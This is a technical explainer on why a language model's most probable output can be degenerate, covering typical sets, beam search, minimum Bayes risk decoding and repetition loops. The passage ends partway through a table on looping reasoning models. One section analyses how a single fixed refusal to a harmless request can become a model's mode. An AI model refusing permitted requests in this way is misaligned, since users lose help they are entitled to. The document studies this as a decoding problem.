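# Why the most likely continuation of good behavior can itself be degenerate

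## Most probable and typical are different things

A sequence model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of some kind of item, usually by predicting one item at a time. The best-known examples are language models, whose items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Developers train a language model by adjusting it to give a large body of human text as high a probability as they can, and the model can then extend a new text token by token. The same method applies to other sequences, such as the moves of a game or the actions of a robot, where the training data might be recordings of people who did the job well.

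Searching for a language model's most probable continuation often produces bad text, though it is an obvious way to try to get good behavior. In machine translation the result may be an empty line, and in storytelling a dull phrase that repeats without end, even where a random draw from the same model reads well enough. Researchers disagree about the cause and the remedy. Some of their disagreement is easier to follow once we know that the most probable outcome over a long sequence is usually different from the typical one, for coin flips as much as for language.

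### How a model scores a whole sequence

At each position a language model computes a distribution over the next token, given everything before it. The chain rule of probability turns these distributions into a probability for the whole sequence:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Typical Sampling* that the vocabulary must include a special token that ends the string, because otherwise the probabilities of all finite strings could not add up to one. The model therefore also predicts when to stop. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so a longer string never has a higher probability than the text it extends. This favors short outputs when the goal is to find the most probable string.

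Products of hundreds of small probabilities are awkward to work with, so people take logarithms. The *surprisal* of a token or sequence is its negative log-probability, $-\log p(y)$. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) call this information content in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and an outcome with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of ten.

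*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Exponentiating it gives the number of equally likely choices that would leave the same uncertainty, which is often easier to picture. For a fair die, that number is six. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, exponentiate the average entropy per token and call the result the branching factor.

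The *mode* of a model is its single most probable sequence. It can be unlike the model's typical output, as the coin example shows.

### A hundred flips of a biased coin

Meister and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and is flipped 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, with probability $0.6^{100}$, or about 6.5 in $10^{23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is less likely by a factor of $1.5^{40}$, roughly ten million. Yet someone who completed a run of 100 flips every second would wait around 500 trillion years, on average, to see 100 heads.

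| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of that many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6.5\times10^{-23}$ | 1 | $6.5\times10^{-23}$ |
| 99 | $4.4\times10^{-23}$ | 100 | $4.4\times10^{-21}$ |
| 80 | $2.0\times10^{-26}$ | $5.4\times10^{20}$ | 0.00001 |
| 70 | $3.4\times10^{-28}$ | $2.9\times10^{25}$ | 0.010 |
| 60 | $5.9\times10^{-30}$ | $1.4\times10^{28}$ | 0.081 |
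| 50 | $1.0\times10^{-31}$ | $1.0\times10^{29}$ | 0.010 |

Changing one head to a tail in the all-heads sequence reduces its probability by a third, but the tail can go in any of 100 places, so getting exactly one tail is about 67 times as likely as getting none. Each further tail reduces a sequence's probability by another third and multiplies the number of possible arrangements again. The increase in arrangements outweighs the loss in probability until there are 40 tails, but not beyond that. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

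In bits, one flip has an entropy of 0.971, and the all-heads sequence has a surprisal of only 0.737 per flip. It is too unsurprising to be a normal result. The *typical set* makes this exact. For sequences of length $T$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, it contains every sequence whose surprisal per symbol lies within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy per symbol:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log p(y)-H\right|<\varepsilon$$

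A sequence with exactly 60 heads meets the condition for any $\varepsilon$, but a sequence of all heads fails it for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.23, however many flips there are, because the gap per flip stays the same. As $T$ grows, the typical set comes to hold nearly all of the probability, spread over roughly $2^{TH}$ sequences that are each improbable.

How much the mode differs from a typical sample depends on how much uncertainty there is. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 37% of 100-flip runs are all heads, so the mode is a common result. For 1,000-flip runs, the figure is about 4 in 100,000. A short answer to a question that leaves little room for choice is like the 100-flip run, while a long story is much less likely to match its mode than even the 1,000-flip run.

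### Does this hold for text?

Tokens, unlike coin flips, depend on one another, so applying the typical set to text needs an argument. The classical theorem behind the typical set assumes a stationary and ergodic process, which means roughly that the rules don't change over time and that all the statistics can be learned from one long run. Meister and colleagues concede that a language model that can end its text violates this assumption, because nothing else is reachable after the end.

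Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that doesn't need it. As a model generates a text, they track the average surprisal of the tokens it draws and the average entropy of the distributions it draws them from. For long texts the two averages converge, however intricately each token depends on the earlier ones. They checked this on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, drawing each token from the 100 most likely. The surprisal of the models' own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy throughout, while the surprisal of a *Harper's Magazine* article under Llama was several standard deviations above it.

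An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was atypical in the opposite direction. Llama gave each correct next token a probability of about 99% on average, and the excerpt's surprisal was clearly below even the tiny entropy of those predictions. Mudireddy and colleagues call such strings over-typical and infer that the model had memorized the excerpt and its training data included the book. Llama would still almost never reproduce the passage when sampling, because at 99% per token, a random continuation departs from the original after about 100 tokens. The excerpt is about as close as real text comes to the run of 100 heads.

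The result for text is somewhat weaker than the one for coins. Its entropy is measured along the path the text happened to take, so the standard for typicality changes with the text. A passage stuck in a repetition loop, with every next token nearly certain, can count as typical because its surprisal and entropy are both low. Some of the very long texts in the experiments were repetitive or ungrammatical but still stayed inside the band. "Typical" describes what a given model tends to produce, and whether that output is any good depends on the model.

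### Ways to get an output

The simplest rule, plain sampling (also called ancestral sampling), draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end token. Each whole sequence is drawn with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so long outputs are nearly always in the typical set, if the model has one in the strict sense.

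Finding the mode is much harder. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search* calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Algorithms can skip most of them. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of course notes on text generation, describes the task as a shortest-path problem in which each token is a step whose length is its surprisal. The general problem is still intractable, so practitioners mostly use approximations. *Mode-seeking decoding* refers to any method, exact or approximate, that looks for the most probable output.

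*Greedy decoding* picks the most likely next token at every step, but this doesn't always produce the most likely sequence. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020) gives a small example. After "The", the model assigns "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The most likely word after "nice" is "woman", at 0.4, while "dog" is followed by "has" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "nice" and produces "The nice woman", with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It misses "The dog has", with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because "dog" is less likely than "nice" as the first choice.

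*Beam search* avoids this by keeping several partial sequences at each step. With a beam width of two, it keeps both "The nice" and "The dog" after the first step, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the two most probable results, so it finds "The dog has". Beam search with a beam width of one is the same as greedy decoding.

Hugging Face also claims that beam search always finds a more probable sequence than greedy decoding, which is false. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. A's best continuation has probability 0.3, so that sequence has probability 0.18. B has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, so those sequences have probability 0.20 each. Greedy decoding follows A, but a beam of width two keeps both B sequences and drops A. If the best next token then has probability 1 after A's continuation and 0.5 after each of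 B's, greedy decoding finishes at 0.18 and beam search at 0.10. A wider beam usually gets closer to the most probable sequence, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Temperature* lies between sampling and greedy decoding. It rescales the next-token probabilities before the draw:

$$p_\tau(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$ the distribution is unchanged. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. For the biased coin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of heads from 0.60 to 0.69. At 0.1 the chance is 0.98, and a run of 100 heads, which almost never occurs at $\tau=1$, occurs about 18% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which produces the mode for the coin but may not for text, as "The nice woman" shows. Truncation sampling, another family of methods, removes the least probable tokens before each draw.

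Users of commercial models have lost some of this choice. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse results on hard reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the two common truncation settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. For those models, the developer largely determines how varied the outputs are, partly through training.

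### Distance between models, and tuning

To say how training changes a distribution one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ averages, over draws from $P$, how much more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. If $P$ is the biased coin and $Q$ is a coin that always lands heads, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite, because $P$ sometimes produces tails and $Q$ never does. But $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is only 0.737 bits per flip, because $Q$ produces only heads, which $P$ also produces fairly often.

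Both directions of KL divergence are used in practice. Meister and colleagues note that ordinary training on text minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$. This penalizes a model heavily for leaving out anything people write, and less for adding some nonsense.

*Preference tuning* uses the other direction. It is further training toward outputs that human or AI raters prefer, and the course chapter University of Notre Dame's *Generation* lays out the common recipe. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each response a score $r$, such that the difference between two scores predicts which response the raters pick. Developers then adjust the language model to raise its expected score. Because the reward model has flaws, and the language model could drift toward bad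 responses that happen to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{tuned}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, that is, the model as it stood before tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The recipe in the chapter also keeps a term for the original training text.)

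If tuning makes the model always give one fixed response, its divergence from the reference model equals the surprisal of that response under the reference model. This penalty is therefore smallest when the fixed response is the reference model's mode, its most probable response.

Real tuning doesn't usually go that far, but it does narrow models. Yang and colleagues compared models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families before and after tuning and found that the branching factor fell by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response it could drop from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible options, the most likely output and a random sample become more similar, so the decoding rule matters less.

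### From text to actions

Four terms from reinforcement learning, the study of training by reward, help extend these ideas to systems that act. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability, given what the system has observed. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of observations and actions, and the *return* is the total reward collected along it. A *return-conditioned policy* predicts actions on the assumption that the trajectory ends with a stated return. Given a high return, it predicts the next action in a successful trajectory.

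The probability of a trajectory is again a product, but the policy supplies only some of the factors, and the environment supplies the rest. A gambler's policy determines whether he places a bet but not how the dice fall. A trajectory can therefore be probable among successful ones because of luck that no policy can reproduce.

### What should one take from a model of good behavior?

Suppose someone has a model of approved behavior, such as careful answers or the recorded actions of experts. Should they take its most likely output, sample from it, or use another rule?

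The University of Notre Dame chapter uses a few prompts to consider when to choose the most likely output and when to sample. Someone who asks for the 123,456,789th digit of π wants the correct digit, not a random draw from a distribution of digits. Someone who asks for a joke would soon tire of the single most probable one. The chapter tentatively suggests the most likely output for translation and factual questions, sampling for creative writing, and something in between for other tasks. Columbia University's notes put more weight on the quality of the model, since better probabilities need less correction afterwards and plain sampling has improved as models have. That seems right, though a faithful model of text that contains some bad answers will also produce some, at about the rate at which people wrote them.

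One explanation is that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad, because the probability of good answers is split among many wordings, while a rare bad answer takes almost the same form every time. Another is that the learned probabilities differ from the true ones in ways that favor repetition. Meister and colleagues argue that text reads as human when its surprisal is close to the entropy, so very probable text carries too little information. A contrary view is that the most likely answer is often the best one, at least when there is a right answer and the errors are spread across many different wrong answers.

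Researchers disagree about why tuned models undergo mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few answers where many would be good. Some attribute it to the tuning objective, and others to raters' preference for familiar answers. For systems that act, some researchers expect a policy conditioned on success to choose good actions, while others expect it to repeat actions that succeeded only by luck. Some would keep an agent safe by holding it close to a model of approved behavior, but critics reply that useless or harmful behavior can also have a high probability under that model. Other researchers would leave the model as it is and change only the sampling rule.

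## The view that even a perfect model can have a bad most likely output

Even if a language model learned its training distribution exactly, giving every text the probability with which it really occurs, its most probable output, or mode, could still be bad. A bad mode therefore doesn't prove that training went wrong, and better training won't necessarily remove it. In the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) bases a test for decoding rules on this idea. Under the test, which Yoshida calls the oracle criterion, a rule should give good results when applied to a perfect model of the training data.

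There are two arguments that searching for the mode, the single most likely output, fails even with a perfect model. The first is that the mode of a long sequence has so little probability that it tells us hardly anything about what the model has learned. The second is that rare but uniform junk in the training data is more probable than any single good text. The arguments are compatible but lead to different remedies.

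### The most likely translation is a rare one

By 2020, researchers knew that neural translation systems produced outputs that were too short, that wider beams often made them worse, and that the mode, the single most likely output, was often an empty line. Researchers mostly blamed the model or its training. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), Eikema and Aziz replied that this evidence came from beam search and the mode, which need not resemble the rest of the distribution. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding means choosing the mode.) An empty mode doesn't imply that the model underestimates the average length of a translation, just as a biased coin can sometimes land tails even though its most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads.

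To check, they trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. On sentences kept out of the training data, they compared human translations, random samples from the model and beam search outputs. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length and in their use of words and word pairs. Beam search outputs were usually shorter, and on nearly every measure they agreed least with the training data.

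They also sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. For sentences like those in training, these translations covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%, and for more than half of these sentences all 1,000 samples were different. The beam search output was among the samples for at most 8.4% of these sentences. Empty translations were rare in all cases. Most sentences had none among their 1,000 samples, and the rest had 1.2 on average.

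The Nepali and Sinhala figures partly reflect how unsure the models were about unfamiliar text, so they don't carry over to a perfect model. The argument also has a gap, because a rare output isn't necessarily a bad one. If all of ten million possible translations are good, the most probable one is good too. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary", but an arbitrary pick from a set of good translations would still be good. To show that the mode is likely to be bad, one must also show either that high probability itself makes text worse or that something bad happens to be very probable.

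### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz don't recommend using a single random sample as the final answer. On METEOR, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, single samples did worse than beam search by up to 14.4 points. Their remedy is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, an older method from speech recognition and translation. It chooses the output that would score best on average if the correct answer were a random draw from the model:

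$$y^*=\arg\max_h\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u(y,h)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $h$ is a candidate translation, and the utility $u(y,h)$ is the score $h$ would get if $y$ were the correct translation.

Suppose a model gives an empty line a probability of 0.28 and each of three five-word translations a probability of 0.24. Let the utility be the share of the five positions where two outputs have the same word, with a score of 1 for two empty lines.

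| Candidate | Probability | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty line) | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A: The meeting starts at noon | 0.24 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| B: The meeting begins at noon | 0.24 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| C: The session starts at noon | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 |

In this example, the mode (the single most likely output) is the empty line. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks translation A because it has the most in common with the other likely outputs. MBR scores each candidate by treating every possible output in turn as the correct answer, weighted by its probability, and the empty line scores only when the output treated as correct is also empty.

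Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the mode when the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, because a candidate's expected utility is then its own probability. Eikema and Aziz point out that nobody evaluates translations this way, since a sentence can have many correct translations. Searching for the mode in effect scores a translation with one word changed the same as an empty one.

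Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and used each as both a candidate and a possible correct answer, for 900 comparisons. Averaged over the six translation directions, MBR scored 30.2 on METEOR against 29.4 for beam search on sentences like those in training, and 28.8 against 28.6 on the test sentences. They write that MBR consistently beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, but on the test sentences it scored lower when translating from either language into English. For German, beam search scored higher throughout, by up to 3.4 points.

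The comparison also favored MBR somewhat, because MBR used METEOR to choose its outputs and METEOR was also the evaluation metric. Still, choosing among 30 random samples with a similarity score roughly matched beam search. That is decent evidence that the distributions contained good translations, but it gives little reason to replace beam search for German translation.

### The likelihood trap

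Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, used human ratings to test whether very probable text is in itself worse. They gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations across a wide range of model probabilities and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale. All the continuations had the same length, so a preference for longer text can't explain the ratings.

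The ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues named this the *likelihood trap*. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was ordinary sports writing, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then began copying the prompt. A much less likely continuation, at −229 for a different prompt, was a string of garbled names.

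In these experiments, fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than the turning point, so more probable samples were generally better. The trap is therefore a problem for anyone who searches hard for the mode, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to favor the likelier samples.

Zhang and colleagues also built a decoder that discards every sequence beyond the turning point and favors the more probable of those that remain. It compared poorly with ordinary token-by-token methods, so avoiding the trap isn't enough to produce good text. They didn't investigate what causes the trap, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a perfect model would have one.

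Meister and colleagues propose a reason that even a perfect model's most likely output can be bad. People use language to convey information at a rate that others can follow. Readers find text with very high surprisal hard to process, and they learn little from text with very low surprisal because they could have guessed most of it. Good text should therefore have a surprisal near the entropy.

They tested this on stories and news summaries. They estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples and had people rate human texts alongside outputs from several decoding methods. The surprisal of both the human texts and the top-rated outputs clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated outputs tended to have much lower surprisal, even when measured per token. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy also received higher ratings on average than the rest.

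This is a correlation, and low-surprisal text is often repetitive, so the raters may simply have disliked repetition. The result is also in some tension with the likelihood trap, where ratings peaked well above the probability of an average sample. Both results could hold if GPT-2's average sample contained mistakes that human writing doesn't, so that raters preferred cleaner, more probable samples, but that explanation relies on modeling error.

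### Locally typical sampling

Meister and colleagues decided against sampling from the typical set in their paper on locally typical sampling, although it is the obvious remedy if good text has average surprisal. Plain sampling of long texts already amounts to this, and readers often find the results incoherent, perhaps because the model is imperfect. The formal definition of the typical set also excludes models that can end their text. It constrains only the average surprisal over a whole text, so a text can count as typical despite a very improbable word if enough of its other words are predictable.

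They therefore apply the condition to every token separately. The surprisal of each token should be close to the entropy $H_t$ of the distribution the model had at that point:

$$\left|-\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})-H_t\right|<\varepsilon$$

The algorithm computes $H_t$ and ranks all next tokens by how close their surprisal is to it. Starting with the closest, it keeps tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then samples from them in proportion to their probabilities.

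If four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. The second token's surprisal is closest to the entropy, differing by 0.25 bits, followed by the first token's, which differs by 0.75. With a cumulative probability threshold of 0.2, the algorithm keeps only the second token, and with a threshold of 0.7 it keeps the first two. It can therefore discard the most likely token, which methods that remove only the least likely tokens never do. When one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero and the algorithm keeps that token.

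Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5. For stories, locally typical sampling reached 4.15 at its best setting, against 4.13 for plain sampling and 4.12 for the human originals, with standard errors of 0.02. For news summaries, beam search scored highest at 4.35, ahead of locally typical sampling at 4.32 and the human summaries at 4.31. These differences are too small to establish much. Locally typical sampling had a clearer benefit for repetition, which stayed near the human level over a wide range of thresholds, while the two truncation methods used for comparison were more sensitive to their settings.

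Meister and colleagues present the algorithm as a correction for imperfect models. A perfect model would not need it, because plain samples would already have the same statistics as human text. Their argument against the mode may still hold for a perfect model.

### Rare junk can outrank good answers

The other possibility was that a bad output could be the most probable one, even under a perfect model. Yoshida introduces this with the example of predicting the next frame of a television broadcast that drops one frame in 1,000 and shows a black screen instead. A perfect model would give the black screen a probability of 0.001. If more than 1,000 different pictures could plausibly come next, all about equally likely, then each has a probability below 0.001, and the model's single best guess is a black screen every time.

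Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out when this happens. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely good outputs and $M$ equally likely bad ones, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is bad. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$. A bad output is the mode when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon>\frac{1}{1+N/M}$$

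Suppose there are 10 bad outputs and 20 good ones, such as 20 translations of a very short sentence. The most likely output is good as long as less than a third of the data is bad. But there might be $2^{100}$ good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper. With the same 10 bad outputs, the bad share of the data would then have to stay below 7.9 in $10^{30}$. One bad example in a trillion is far above that limit, so the most likely output would be bad, even though someone sampling from the model would see a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

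Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs *low-entropy distractors*. They can be extremely rare as a group and still include the most likely output, as long as they are nearly all alike. An empty line is the clearest example because it can be written in only one way. An exact copy of the source sentence is another, for the same reason.

Real outputs aren't equally likely, but the typical set allows a rough version of the same calculation. If good texts of $L$ words have an entropy of $h$ bits per word, there are about $2^{hL}$ typical ones, each with a probability of about $2^{-hL}$. A distractor with probability $p$ outranks them once

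$$L>\frac{\log_2(1/p)}{h}$$

If good text carries one bit of information per word, a distractor with a probability of one in a million is more likely than a typical good text once texts are longer than about 20 words. An unusually predictable good text might still be more likely than the distractor, just as a run of 100 heads is more likely than any typical run of flips when the coin is biased toward heads. The most likely output is then either junk or an atypical good text.

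Yoshida found such junk in Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings that developers have widely used to train translation systems. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs match a German text with an empty English one, and the empty line is the most common English "translation" in the collection. A probability of 0.39% is about one in $2^8$, so on average the empty line would be more likely than any single good translation of a sentence that leaves the translator more than eight choices between two equally good options.

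Yoshida argues that related errors remain even after developers filter out empty lines, as many do. In one Europarl pair, "And" is the entire translation of a German sentence that means "And the lyrics continue". A model trained on such truncated translations might reasonably assign some probability to an empty one. Yoshida asks whether the reader, having seen these examples, would risk $1,000 to win $1 on a bet that new data contain no empty translations. Most people wouldn't, so they too assign some probability to an empty line.

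This is a fair point about inference, but it weakens the claim. If the filtered data really contain no empty lines, a model that assigns them any probability has made an error, even if a reasonable one. Yoshida and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 on a clean collection of short stories, and its most likely output was still empty for 28.7% of prompts. They concede that this was model error.

### When the most likely answer is a refusal

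A refusal can be a low-entropy distractor too. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 equally likely good answers to a harmless request and one fixed refusal with a probability of 1%. The answers share the other 99%, so each has a probability of 0.099%. The refusal is the mode because it is about ten times as likely as any single answer, even though sampling produces a good answer 99% of the time. It would stop being the mode only if its probability fell below about 0.1%.

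A decoder that works token by token may still miss the refusal. If half of the good answers begin with the same word, that word is much more likely than the first word of the refusal, so greedy decoding picks it and goes on to produce an answer. The risk of returning the refusal is greatest with exact search, and with wide beam search if the refusal stays in the beam for the first few steps.

Yoshida makes the case with a request for a sonnet about language processing. A sonnet has around 100 words, so even at one bit per word there are some $2^{100}$ possible sonnets. Suppose preference tuning left a model with exactly the outputs that raters gave the top mark. "I can't." would enter this distribution whenever the untuned model wrote it and a rater mistakenly gave it the top mark. For it to be less probable than each sonnet, at least one of these two events would need a probability below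 one in a quadrillion, but raters misread texts and press wrong buttons far more often than that.

Yoshida acknowledges that actual tuning doesn't produce that distribution. A model can earn the highest reward by writing the same good sonnet every time. When Yoshida sampled 20 such sonnets from OpenAI's GPT-4 in July 2023, 18 of them began with "Upon". A model with so little variety may give its most likely sonnet a higher probability than any refusal. The argument applies more to a model that keeps a wide range of good answers, which is also what one would want from a model that writes poems.

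### Searching with the junk ruled out

If the trouble is a small amount of junk on top of many good outputs, one can leave the junk out of the search. Yoshida and colleagues call this *attribute-conditional search*. Instead of the most probable output overall, one looks for the most probable output that has a stated attribute, such as a certain length:

$$y^*_{\text{cond}}=\arg\max_y\,p(y\mid x,\,A(y)=a)$$

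$A(y)$ is the attribute of output $y$, and $a$ is its desired value. Conditioning on $A(y) = a$ removes every output with another value and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. In the television example, the attribute would be "not a black screen".

In one example, the source text was a Chinese headline about bombs that killed four people at tourist sites in Thailand. The translation model's most probable output was an empty line. Among outputs of exactly 12 tokens, the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." That sentence was less than a fifth as probable as the empty line, but it is a usable translation.

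Ruling out one kind of degenerate output may reveal others. Yoshida raises the possibility that the most probable 20,000-word translation of the thesis is a single term repeated 20,000 times. The results for short outputs are encouraging, but the compute needed for exact search at a fixed length grows quickly with that length, and Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens.

For longer texts they use a modified beam search. To rank unfinished outputs given the attribute, one can apply Bayes' rule to each token:

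$$p(y_i\mid y_{<i},a)=p(y_i\mid y_{<i})\,\frac{p(a\mid y_{\le i})}{p(a\mid y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and $y_{\le i}$ includes the token at that position. When one multiplies these terms over a whole sequence, each numerator cancels the next denominator. Up to a constant that is the same for every candidate, the score is

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_t)+\log p(a\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

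The second term is the log-probability that the finished output will have the attribute, given the text so far. A separate classifier trained for this purpose estimates it.

They tried this on LLaMA-7B, an older Llama model not tuned to follow instructions. Over 248 instructions, human raters preferred the new method's output 55% of the time and ordinary beam search's output 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. But the attribute in this test was a good score from a reward model, so the search was steering toward answers people like as well as away from junk. Yoshida and colleagues list this as a limitation. The experiment shows that the method can improve outputs, but it is weak evidence that good text was only slightly less likely than the junk.

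### Giving up the mode or cleaning it

Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its samples, but disagrees about why the mode fails. If the mode were bad because it has so little probability, the most probable output of a given length should be at least as bad, since it can't be more probable than the mode. The headline about Thailand is evidence against this. Yoshida thinks the ranking is still informative once the distractors are gone, so it makes sense to remove them and keep searching for the mode. Eikema and Aziz see no reason to favor the most probable output, and would choose the one that agrees best with the rest of the distribution.

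In practice, cleaning requires someone to name the defect in advance. This is easy for empty lines but harder for refusals, because some requests should be refused, and a search that excludes refusals would answer those too. MBR doesn't need a list of defects, but it does need good outputs to resemble one another. In the example of 1,000 answers and a single refusal, if the refusal has nothing in common with any answer, its expected score equals its probability. If that probability is 1%, an answer scores higher as long as the answers are, on average, just over 1% similar to one another. If it is 30%, they must be about 43% similar. Translations of one sentence might well be that similar, but 1,000 different stories probably aren't, in which case MBR would return the refusal.

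Cleaning does not fix dullness. Yoshida describes sentences with four slots, such as "Joe eats delicious toast". In each slot, one common word has a probability of 10%, and 90 rarer words have 1% each. About 66% of these sentences contain no common word, but the mode consists of the four common ones. These sentences contain no junk to remove, and a perfect model would have the same mode. Yoshida thinks such a mode would be acceptable, perhaps even preferable, in a translation of technical documentation, but not of fiction, where readers want the translator's own style.

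## Models learn the wrong probabilities, and repetition follows

Even a perfect model can have a bad mode, but real models are also imperfect. When one repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit, there is good reason to think that training left it with the wrong probabilities. The best evidence comes from models trained to imitate other models, because we can compare the copy with the original.

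### What beam search got out of GPT-2

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the problem widely known in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 continue the opening words of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding got stuck 73.66% of the time and beam search with a width of 16 did 28.94% of the time, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for plain sampling. The beam search figure is lower than the greedy one partly because wider beams produced shorter texts. At a width of 64 or more, the highest-scoring continuation was to stop immediately.

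Beam search worked correctly, finding text that was far more probable under GPT-2 than what people write. GPT-2's *perplexity*, the number of equally likely choices that would give the same average surprisal per token, was 12.38 on human text and 1.48 on beam search text.

Such probable text repeats because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. After a few copies, one more copy barely lowers the text's log probability, while a new sentence lowers it by several bits per word, so a search for the most probable text tends to stay in the loop.

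Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. They suspected, as Meister and colleagues later did, that people avoid text that is too predictable. This would explain why good text isn't the most probable, but not why loops are so probable. Some of the rise in a sentence's probability as it repeats may be accurate. People rarely write a sentence three times in a row, but when they do, as in a chorus or on a spam page, a fourth copy is fairly likely. We still need to explain how a model reaches the third copy.

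### Students that loop more than their teachers

Repetition is a problem again in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Many of them loop heavily even when the ordinary chat models from the same family hardly loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A looser criterion, a run of ten tokens appearing ten times, flagged many more responses, but nearly all the extra ones they read were false alarms, such as responses that repeated a formula because the calculation needed it.

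All nine models looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, six of them gave these results:

| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ-32B's output | 1.5 billion | 30% |
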